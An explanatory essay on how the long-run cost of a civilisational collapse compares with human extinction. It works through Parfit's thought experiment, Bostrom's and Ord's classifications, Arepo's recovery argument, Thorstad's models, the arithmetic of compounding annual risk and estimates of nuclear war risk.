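# The long-run cost of civilisational collapse compared with human extinction

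## Collapse, extinction and how their costs are compared

A civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of industrial technology and large-scale organisation, with some humans surviving. Human extinction is the death of all humans, with no human descendants. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could conceivably cause either. Philosophers who study humanity's long-term future have mostly concentrated on extinction, because it ends every possible human future, while the survivors of a collapse can start again. How much worse extinction is than collapse therefore depends on what happens to the survivors. They might never rebuild, or they might rebuild and then fare worse than the present civilisation would have done.

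"Fruit-picking as an existential risk", an October 2025 essay by an author who writes as Arepo, makes the fullest case for worrying that a single collapse could be almost as bad as extinction. It was published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Arepo argues that each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one needs longer to get through the same dangers. Whether a collapse could be that bad depends on a few quantities, and on terms that writers use differently.

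### Terms

A global catastrophe is any disaster that does grave harm across much of the world. Most fall far short of collapse in the strict sense, which is the loss of industry and large-scale organisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the two world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population over the past century, and industry survived all three. The EA Forum's reference entry *Civilizational collapse* uses the term more loosely, for a drastic and extended fall in population or in social, political or economic complexity across essentially the whole world. A plague that killed half of humanity but left the power stations running would be a collapse under the forum's definition but not under the strict one.

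An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example. A permanent collapse would be another, even if humans lived on for millions of years as farmers or foragers, so "existential catastrophe" and "extinction" are not synonyms, though people often treat them as such.

The time of perils is the period in which a civilisation can cause its own collapse but is not yet secure against it. Arepo dates the start of the present one to about 1945, with the first nuclear bombs. If things go well, it ends in long-run success, meaning a lasting, secure state. In Arepo's models this state is a stable interstellar civilisation, on the reasoning that a disaster on one planet cannot kill the people living on the others.

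Recovery, finally, means only regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could again destroy itself. A civilisation that has recovered in this sense is back at something like 1945, with the whole time of perils still ahead of it. Some writers use "recovery" to mean a return to today's position with today's prospects, which implicitly assumes that the second attempt will go as well as the first would have.

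### Parfit's three outcomes

Comparisons of collapse with extinction usually start from a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. The first involves 99 times as many deaths as the second, and he supposed that most people would judge it the greater. He himself believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

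Parfit's reason was the length of the future. He said the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He compared this whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (ten thousand years out of a billion is 0.86 seconds). He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would mourn the lost happiness. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the lost achievements, since the greatest ones probably lie in future centuries.

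Parfit treats the 99% war as leaving the rest of human history intact, which is correct only if the surviving 1%, some 80 million people at today's population, would very probably rebuild and go on. He did not state this premise, but later writers tend to supply it in retelling the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after the smaller war. Hear This Idea's podcast write-up *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* includes the supposition that the remaining 1% eventually recover. If they would not, nearly as much would be lost in the 99% war as in the total one, and the large difference Parfit saw between them would shrink to very little.

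The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about a century and ten million more years of human existence. He put the stakes of extinction at a million times those of a nuclear war that kills "only" hundreds of millions. That ratio depends heavily on the premise that the smaller war's direct deaths are its only harm. If the war also took away one hundredth of humanity's chance of having those ten million years, its expected toll would rise by 5 trillion lives, and the ratio would fall to about a hundred.

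Parfit's guess about most people turns out to be right, unless they are told that the survivors would recover and go on to a very long and better future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to compare his three outcomes, with 80% dead in place of 99%. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one judged the step from 80% dead to extinction to be larger than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when participants were told that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future. They reached 77% and 67% when participants were told that humanity would recover and go on to a very long future better than today in every way. The study does not separate the effect of recovery from that of a long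 or happy future, because participants were told about them together. It would be interesting to know how people answer when told that the survivors remain subsistence farmers permanently.

### Existential or not

Bostrom turned Parfit's concern into a classification of risks. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential. He grades risks by scope and severity, and calls a risk existential only if it would affect all or nearly all future generations and would kill them or drastically and permanently lower their quality of life. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* made the same distinction between terminal risks and "endurable" ones, which cause great destruction but leave people able to recover or cope.

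Bostrom then distinguishes four classes of existential risk. In the first, humanity goes extinct. In the second, which he calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest feasible control over nature. In the third, it reaches maturity in a badly and irreparably flawed way, and in the fourth, it reaches maturity well but later ruins its prospects. Permanent stagnation includes both a collapse from which nobody ever recovers and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom is sceptical of both. He writes that one might expect a civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. An endless cycle needs a cause that is strong enough to bring civilisation down every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur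 despite whatever each civilisation learns from the last. The more cycles one imagines, the more likely it becomes that one of them ends in maturity or ruin instead. Bostrom does not say which of these is more likely. Arepo's argument amounts to a claim that the chance of reaching maturity falls with each cycle.

The philosopher Toby Ord sorts outcomes in much the same way in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to the EA Forum entry, his three main types of existential catastrophe are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He does not count a collapse that humanity could recover from as an existential catastrophe.

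Arepo objects that classifying disasters by whether they destroy humanity's potential treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. If humanity starts with a 50% chance of long-run success and every collapse halves the remaining chance, then after four collapses the chance is about 3%. No single collapse destroys humanity's potential, since the survivors could always, in principle, still succeed. Each collapse would therefore be classed as harmless, even though the four together remove nearly all of humanity's chance of success. Arepo concludes that, on this picture, everything both is and is not an existential risk.

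The objection applies more to the habit of sorting events into categories than to Bostrom's practical advice. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A collapse that lowers this probability from 50% to 40% is bad by that rule, however it is classified. But the labels make it easy to set recoverable collapses aside without first asking how much they lower that probability.

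### The unit of extinction

Arepo's alternative is to price every event by the change it makes to the probability of long-run success:

cost of an event = P(success before the event) − P(success after the event)

Extinction takes the probability to zero, so its cost is the whole of the probability that humanity had. Dividing by that amount gives a measure in which extinction today counts as 1:

cost in units of extinction = [P(success before) − P(success after)] ÷ P(success before)

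Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of success and a collapse would reduce it to 40%. Extinction would remove all 50 percentage points and the collapse removes 10, so the collapse is as bad as 0.2 extinctions. If the chance had started at 20%, the same 10-point drop would be as bad as 0.5 extinctions, because it would remove half of that chance.

The formula leaves out centuries of lost progress because, as Bostrom remarks, a delay of even several million years is "brief" beside the time the universe has left. If a collapse only postponed success by a thousand years, its long-run cost on this reckoning would be close to zero. The deaths and misery of the collapse itself would be immense, but they too are tiny compared with the numbers at stake later.

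Those numbers are also why Arepo ties success to leaving the Earth. By Bostrom's calculation, a billion people living on this planet for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. His lower bound for biological humans across the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² such lives. A future spent entirely on Earth would then contain one 10¹⁶th as many lives as an interstellar one could. Arepo therefore extends Parfit's comparison, arguing that the gap between an Earth-bound future and an interstellar one is far larger than the gap between extinction and an Earth-bound future.

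So the measure treats success as worth everything and all other futures as worth practically nothing. This yes-or-no view of outcomes is slightly at odds with Arepo's complaint about a yes-or-no view of events. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise a similar assumption in Bostrom's rule, that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. The unit still works without this assumption if it measures expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, instead of only the probability of success. Costs can then exceed 1. If the prospect before a disaster was worth 50 and the disaster leaves one worth −10, a future worse than none, the cost is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2 extinctions. An event that improves humanity's prospects has a negative cost.

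### What the comparison takes for granted

Two assumptions sit under all of this. One is that future lives count. Bostrom states it openly for his simplest case: the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person exists yet. Reasons of other kinds for wanting humanity to survive do not always give the same ranking of collapse and extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions philosophers who hold that humanity itself is a thing worth conserving. For them extinction could be far worse than collapse even if the survivors never rebuilt anything, because humanity would still be there. Someone who cares about Parfit's arts and sciences would see a permanent collapse as losing nearly as much as extinction does. (Whether the long future would be good at all is a further doubt, which Parfit himself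 came to feel.)

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so people who are never born because of extinction lose nothing. The difference between 99% and 100% of people dying then matters mainly because of the deaths of the last 1%, and a collapse that kills nearly everyone is nearly as bad as extinction whether or not the survivors rebuild.

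The other assumption is that expected value is the right guide to choice. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, explain that on this theory a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than the certainty of saving one, because it saves 100 lives in expectation. By the same reasoning, a collapse that costs 0.2 extinctions represents the same expected loss as an extinction event one fifth as likely. Coleman and colleagues note that there are rival theories, some designed specifically for extinction, such as a precautionary principle that gives strict priority to avoiding the worst outcome. Anyone who holds such a principle will reject any exchange rate between collapses and extinctions.

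### Recovery and what comes after it

No civilisation can reach long-run success after a collapse without first recovering. The probability of success after a collapse is therefore a product:

P(success after collapse) = P(recovery after collapse) × P(success given recovery)

The rebuilding probability, q, is the probability of recovery, which covers both surviving and rebuilding. In the example above, a collapse reduced the chance of success from 50% to 40%. Survivors might have only an 80% chance of rebuilding, but then have the same prospects as we do now (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). Or they might be certain to rebuild, but then have only a 40% chance of success. The cost is 0.2 extinctions in both cases.

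Many people who have thought about collapse seem to assume, usually without saying so, that a rebuilt civilisation would have the same odds as today's. On this view, humanity has industrialised once, so it can do so again and then continue as before. If that is right, the cost of a collapse in units of extinction is 1 − q, where q is the chance of recovery, and anyone confident of rebuilding can be fairly relaxed about collapse. A 95% chance of recovery gives a cost of 0.05. But if the rebuilt civilisation's odds were half of today's, the same 95% chance would give a cost of 0.525.

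Most published work addresses only the chance of recovery. The reading list in the EA Forum entry ranges from the causes of past collapses to whether survivors would die out and how they might restart industry. Work on whether a recovered civilisation would go on to succeed is scarcer and more recent. It includes Arepo's posts, which began in 2022, and William MacAskill's "Rerunning the Time of Perils", from December 2025. A rebuilt civilisation's odds of success depend on how much risk it faces in each year of its time of perils and how many years that period lasts.

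## What a yearly risk implies over centuries

A civilisation with a 0.3% chance of collapsing in any given year has a 99.7% chance of getting through the first. To get through two years it must survive the first and then the second, and the chance of that is 0.997 × 0.997, or 99.4%. Each further year multiplies the result by 0.997 again. A civilisation with an annual collapse risk of r therefore survives N years with probability

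P(no collapse in N years) = (1 − r)^N

In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo uses this formula for the chance that today's civilisation reaches security without collapsing first. Arepo tries yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.6%, and a time of perils lasting 120, 155 or 360 years. The shortest length comes from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony will take, a method Arepo acknowledges is unscientific. The middle one comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave roughly even odds of a self-sustaining Mars colony by 2100. The period is counted from 1945, so 80 years have passed and 40, 75 or 280 remain.

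| Annual collapse risk | 40 years to go | 75 years to go | 280 years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% | 76% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 80% | 43% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 30% | 1% |

Even at the highest of these yearly risks, a civilisation is more likely than not to survive 40 years, but it has almost no chance of surviving 280. Doubling the length of the dangerous period squares the chance of surviving it, so a civilisation with a 60% chance of surviving one period has a 36% chance of surviving two.

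Many forecasts give a risk per century. If R is the risk per century, the conversions are

R = 1 − (1 − r)^100

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/100)

A 10% risk per century is about 0.105% a year, very close to the 0.1% found by dividing by 100. Division is inaccurate for larger risks. A 1% yearly risk comes to 63% a century, not 100%, because the risk in a later year counts only if no catastrophe has happened before then.

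If the risk of collapse is a constant r per year, the average wait for a collapse is 1/r years. To see why, call the average wait W. One year passes, and with probability 1 − r it ends without a collapse, leaving the same average wait ahead. That gives W = 1 + (1 − r)W, and hence W = 1/r. At 0.1% a year the average wait is 1,000 years, although half of all such civilisations would collapse within 693 years, because a few very long-lived ones raise the average. Since the risk is constant, a civilisation that has already lasted 900 years still has an average of 1,000 years left.

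### When nobody knows the rate

When r is uncertain, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances at each plausible value, weighted by how likely each value is. Compounding the average value of r instead can give a badly wrong answer. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.6%, and security is 280 years away, the chance of reaching security is 76% at the lower rate and 1% at the higher, or about 38% overall. Compounding the average rate of 0.85% gives only 9%.

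Using the average rate understates the chance of survival because survival is much more sensitive to r when r is low. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.85% lowers the chance of survival from 76% to 9%, while lowering the risk from 1.6% to 0.85% raises the chance only from 1% to 9%. Because (1 − r)^N is convex in r, the average of the survival chances is always at least as high as the survival chance at the average rate. Almost all of the 38% comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.1%.

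The estimate of yearly risk should fall as years pass without a collapse. A century without one is 90% likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 20% likely if it is 1.6%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after such a century, be 82% confident in the lower one, and their estimate of the next year's risk would fall from 0.85% to 0.37%. Compounding 0.85% for 280 years assumes that the estimate never changes, however many years pass without a collapse.

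*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the EA Forum, criticises forecasts of nuclear war on these grounds. A fixed risk of 5% a year leaves a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century, while a model that starts at 5% but lowers its estimate as peaceful years pass gives a 17% chance. With inputs the post describes as more realistic, the chance of war within a century is 76% with a fixed rate and 57% with updating. Converting a long-range forecast into a yearly one has the same problem. In the example above, a 38% chance of surviving 280 years converts to a constant risk of 0.34% a year, although the right figure for next year is 0.85%.

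The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of human extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The same post mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If Stern's 0.1% and a rate of 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Using the average of the two rates instead would give 0.4%. In a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks, cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman's general result that over long periods, the lowest plausible rate determines the average rate.

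Averaging the rates is right only if the risk varies at random from year to year. If each year is equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 1.6% risk, regardless of the year before, then good and bad years even out and the chance of surviving 280 years is 9%. It is a mistake to average over lasting facts that nobody knows, such as how reliable the safeguards on nuclear weapons are, because safeguards that are good in one year are good in every year.

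### Rates that rise and fall

There is no particular reason for r to stay the same for centuries. New weapons may raise it, and so may cheaper versions of old ones, which more people can get. Better defences may lower it. If the risks in successive years are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, which for small risks is very nearly e^−(r₁ + r₂ + …), where e is about 2.718. When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival therefore depends almost entirely on their sum.

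If the yearly risk of collapse starts at 0.1% and doubles every 50 years, a civilisation has about a 3% chance of surviving 280 years, compared with 76% if the risk stays at 0.1%. If the risk starts at 0.5% and halves every 50 years, the civilisation has about a 70% chance of never collapsing. At a constant 0.5%, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years is under 1%. So a civilisation that starts with a much higher risk can still have far better long-run prospects if that risk keeps falling.

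The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If it were one in 100 in year 100, one in 200 in year 200 and so on, it would approach zero, but collapse would still be certain eventually because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes state risks, which humanity faces for as long as it remains in some condition, from step risks, which it faces once, while making a transition. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Most of that risk comes from artificial intelligence, which the commenter considers a step risk. Converting Ord's figure to a yearly rate and extending it over the next thousand years would count the same transition ten times.

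Other dangers depend on what a civilisation has already done. In the simulations of collapse and recovery in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), resource depletion is the main cause of collapse in six of the seven scenarios prone to it.

The record since 1945 cannot show whether the risk is rising or falling. The chance of eighty years without a collapse is about 67% if the yearly risk was 0.5% throughout. It is about the same if the risk climbed steadily from zero to 1%, or fell steadily from 1% to zero, since the yearly risks add up to the same total. But the chance of avoiding a collapse over the next 80 years is again 67% if the rate is constant, about 30% if it goes on climbing to 2%, and close to 100% if it has fallen to zero and stays there.

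Forecasts for several dates are more informative than a forecast for one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate a "peril rate", the extra yearly risk of death once dangerous new technology arrives. Such forecasts can also show whether people expect the risk to rise or fall. Someone who in 2026 puts the chance of a disaster by 2050 at 5%, and believes the yearly rate is constant, should put the chance by 2100 at about 15%. A much higher answer implies that they expect the rate to rise. A lower answer could mean that they expect the world to become safer, or only that they think the rate is constant but are unsure what it is, and expect to lower their estimate if nothing happens.

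Historians have asked whether civilisations become more fragile with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* borrows a classification from biology. Humans die mostly in old age, house sparrows at much the same rate throughout life, and clams mostly when young. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, finds that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE followed the human pattern. A statistical study of empires by Samuel Arbesman suggests instead that collapse is largely random and does not depend on age, as with sparrows. Even if historians settled the matter, we would learn little about r, because the fall of the Qin dynasty, for example, did not bring down the rest of the world, and the Qin had no technology that could have done so.

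Direct evidence about causes seems more useful: whether serious nuclear false alarms are becoming rarer, how many people could make a dangerous pathogen, and whether detection and vaccines are keeping pace. None of this evidence gives a yearly risk by itself, but it can show whether the risk is rising or falling.

### Thorstad's argument

If risk stays high, collapse and extinction both threaten a future that was unlikely to last anyway. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses this to argue against treating the prevention of existential catastrophe as astronomically important. People who think prevention is that important also tend to think the risk is high, and he argues that a high risk undermines their view of its importance.

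His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, v, and the same existential risk, R. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − R) + v(1 − R)² + v(1 − R)³ + …

Everything in this sum depends on getting through the present century, which has probability 1 − R. Those who get through it have had one century, worth v, and face the same prospect again, worth V. So V = (1 − R)(v + V), which gives

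V = v(1 − R)/R

With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. With a 0.1% risk per century, it is worth 999 such centuries.

Surviving this century is worth v + V, which equals v/R. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fR, so it is worth fR × v/R, or fv, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point off a 2% risk is worth half a century, while one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century.

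Thorstad then tries two more generous versions of the model. In the first, the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 49,950 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. In the second, every century has the same value, but one action cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them. At a 20% risk, that action is worth only five ninths of a century.

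The model weakens the case for ignoring the immediate harm of a collapse, because that harm is larger relative to extinction when the expected future is short. Suppose the deaths and misery of a collapse are as bad as an ordinary century is good. The harm is then equal in size to v, the value of one such century. That is a quarter of the loss from extinction if the future is worth 4v, and about a thousandth if it is worth 999v.

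The model also depends heavily on what R measures. *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that only a risk of extinction shortens the future in this way. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whose descendants might last until an asteroid or supervolcano killed them. If 20% of centuries brought a collapse, but nine in ten collapses led to a recovery with the old prospects intact, the risk of a permanent loss would be 2% per century. The future would then be worth about 49 centuries, ignoring the time spent recovering. Arepo, however, disputes that a recovery would leave the old prospects intact.

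### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad says the best reply to his argument is the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that humanity is in an era of elevated extinction risk, and that if humanity survives this era, the risk will be permanently and substantially lower (Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*).

Thorstad shows how much difference this could make. Let the time of perils last M centuries, each with risk R, and let V_safe be the value of the future once they are over. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

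fv[1 − (1 − R)^M] + fR(1 − R)^(M − 1) × V_safe

The first part is always less than one century's value, so the total depends almost entirely on the second. With a risk of 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, V_safe is 999v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. (The text of a late draft gives 160, but the formula and table both give 16.) If the time of perils lasts ten centuries, the figure falls to 2.8, and at fifty centuries it is 0.1. If the danger lasts two centuries but the risk afterwards is 1%, it is 1.6. The reply therefore works only if the danger is brief and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend, who has good reason to take precautions, with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

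In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting safety and finds none strong enough. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as unity and patience, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the population each of their governments cares about by at most 20. That would strengthen their reasons to reduce risk, but by far less than the argument requires.

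A more rigorous case comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety, and risk rises for a time before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he has several doubts. In the model, consumption creates the danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. Finally, the result depends on societies spending the ideal amount on safety, when each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

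Thorstad's last objection concerns space settlement, which Arepo's models equate with security. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century. Most of his one-in-six total comes from engineered pathogens and AI, either of which might well reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would be much harder to destroy together, but Thorstad thinks they won't exist for many millennia. If he is right, even the longest time of perils in Arepo's models, 360 years, is far too short.

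In his comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman is more hopeful and expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pandemics, local production to let economies regrow after disruption, and well-behaved AI to block dangerous AI and enforce treaties indefinitely. Thorstad's paper leaves AI aside as too large a subject, so it does not cover the part of Shulman's case that depends on AI.

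Shulman does not need to be certain of any of this. Someone might think it 90% likely that a 20% risk per century will last forever, and only 10% likely that it will drop to one in a million per century after two centuries. On those odds, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 1,600 centuries to civilisation's expected future. Nearly all of that gain comes from the less likely case because, as in the earlier arithmetic of uncertain rates, the safest possibility accounts for most of the expected future.

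Thorstad replies that we should require extensive argument for a bold claim about the distant future before assigning it even a 10% probability. That seems reasonable, but it is less clear that this claim is so bold. Humanity has survived for some 200,000 years, so the risk cannot have been anywhere near 20% per century for most of that time. Anyone who accepts that it is 20% per century today has already accepted that the risk can change enormously, so a later fall would be less surprising. The size of the change so far depends on how high the yearly risk is now.

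## Estimates of the yearly risk

Published estimates of catastrophic risk measure several different events. Some give the chance of a trigger, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered pathogen. Others give the chance that a large share of humanity dies, or that everyone does. Hardly any give the chance of a collapse, although that is what the annual collapse risk, r, requires. Anyone who starts from a trigger has to multiply:

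yearly risk of collapse = yearly risk of the trigger × chance that the trigger causes a collapse

Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year, and one such war in ten would end industry everywhere. Nuclear war then adds 0.1 percentage points to r, the yearly risk of collapse. Using the 1% chance of war instead would make this figure ten times too high. Using the risk of extinction, which might be one in a million per year, would make it a thousand times too low.

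### Natural extinction

The best-supported figures are for human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. This method accounts for natural hazards that nobody has thought of, which would be missed by adding up the risks of known hazards.

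They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ were high, 200,000 years of survival would be an extraordinary piece of luck. To find the rate at which surviving that long has probability p, they solve e^(−μt) = p, which gives

μ = −ln(p) ÷ t

For p = one in a million, the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year, and they consider a higher rate practically impossible. For p = one in ten, the rate is 1 in 87,000 a year, and they consider a higher rate unlikely. A record ten times as long makes the bound ten times lower. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about 2 million years, so using its record lowers the bound of 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

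These are upper bounds, and a natural risk of one in a billion would fit the record just as well. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 also depends on how plausible each rate seemed before anyone looked at the record, so the calculation alone does not show that this probability is 90%.

Survivorship bias could distort this calculation. Anyone who does it will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be around to do it if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by supposing that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. They model the timing of this step in four ways: as a chance event with constant probability, a chance event that becomes likelier over time, a series of chance events, and a fixed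 delay.

If the step has a constant probability, the bias is small. However slow the step is, the bound of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser bound less than doubles. To see why, suppose that extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. Nearly all species like ours would die out before developing science, and the few that developed it would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average. A species with a 200,000-year history therefore still has good evidence that its risk was low.

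The reasoning fails if the delay is fixed. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would have survived at least that long, so our own survival record would be no evidence about the risk. The models with a rising probability or a series of events come close to a fixed delay when an early arrival of science is almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed delay implausible, because biological and cultural change always depends partly on chance. Their bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on whether humans survived.

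The method works only for dangers that were present throughout the record, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Eighty years without a nuclear collapse rule out very little. By the one-in-ten standard, they count only against rates above 2.8% a year, and that is higher than any rate Arepo considers. (Survivorship bias is at least a smaller problem here, since a collapse would leave people who could notice that it had happened.)

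The method is also of little use for estimating the risk of collapse from natural causes. Stone Age foragers might survive an eruption that would ruin a world dependent on global harvests and electricity. The risk researcher Seth Baum has cautioned that the bound does not account for how long-standing hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

### Nuclear near misses

Arepo's highest yearly rate, 1.6%, comes from the near misses of the Cold War. In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo estimates the chance that each of three episodes would have ended without a nuclear war, then multiplies the three probabilities.

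During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the risk of war at "between 1 in 3 and even". Arepo takes the lower figure, which leaves a 2/3 chance of peace. In the same crisis, the three commanding officers of a Soviet submarine all had to approve a nuclear launch, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Since one officer in three refused, Arepo gives each a one-third chance of refusing. All three would then have agreed with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30, leaving a 0.70 chance of no launch. Later in the Cold War, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report what looked like an American missile attack. Arepo supposes an even chance that someone in his position would have reported it, and an even chance that his superiors would then have fired back, so peace had a 0.75 chance. The result is

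2/3 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.35

On these numbers, the world had a 35% chance of getting through the past 80 years without a nuclear war, which is equivalent to a risk of 1.3% a year. Arepo raises the yearly figure to 1.6% to allow for the other near misses, for signs that nuclear risk is growing, and for catastrophes of other kinds.

Two of the three factors come from the Cuban crisis and may count one danger twice. Kennedy did not know about the events on the submarine, but he may well have allowed for accidents and insubordination in general. If his estimate already covers them, the submarine factor should be left out. The chance of peace is then 2/3 × 0.75, or 50%, and the yearly risk falls to 0.9%.

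Arepo also assumes that a launch from the submarine would certainly have led to nuclear war, but gives Petrov's superiors an even chance of holding back. If a launch from the submarine also had only an even chance of leading to war, and all three factors were kept, the yearly risk would be 1.1%.

Other corrections raise the figure. Petrov said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have followed instructions and reported the attack. If nine in ten officers would have done so, the yearly risk is 1.7%. The one-third chance of refusal may also be too high because of survivorship bias. If all three officers had agreed to launch, Arepo might never have been able to write the essay. Anyone living comfortably enough to study the record later was therefore likely to find at least one refusal in it, even if officers almost never refuse.

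The near misses support an estimate of roughly 1% a year for the risk of nuclear war, if one accepts guesses about what a few people would have done. All of the near misses happened in the first half of the nuclear age, so averaging their risk over 80 years gives a fair estimate for next year only if the danger is about the same now as it was then.

But a nuclear war might not cause a collapse. Its effects would depend heavily on whether smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, which climate scientists dispute. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill an expected 5.5 billion people. Even with that many deaths, over two billion people would survive, some of them in countries far from the fighting that might keep their industry. If a tenth of nuclear wars caused a worldwide collapse,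 a war risk of 0.9% to 1.7% a year would mean a yearly collapse risk of 0.09% to 0.17%. If half did, the collapse risk would be 0.45% to 0.85%.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

Most published estimates of the risk of nuclear war are lower than Arepo's. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, collects several of them. It cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 5% chance of a "full-scale" nuclear war over the next century, or 0.05% a year. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate is around 3%, or 0.03% a year. Rodriguez combined estimates from experts and skilled forecasters into a yearly risk of 0.38% for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Martin Hellman, an engineer, modelled how a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis might escalate into war between the same two countries, and estimated the risk at 0.02% to 0.5%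 a year.

The newest estimate in the collection is from 2025, when Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, or about 0.26% a year. A war counts if two countries each detonate at least 50 sizeable weapons outside their own territory, or if three countries each detonate at least ten. A war with a hundred detonations, though terrible, might not end industry outside the countries that fought it.

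Shulman and Thornley consider it reckless to put the risk of nuclear war this century below 1%, or about 0.01% a year. They mention the many close calls in a single lifetime, leaders who behave irrationally under pressure, and new technology that may upset deterrence. These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but they do not help much in choosing between a yearly risk of 0.05% and one of 0.5%.

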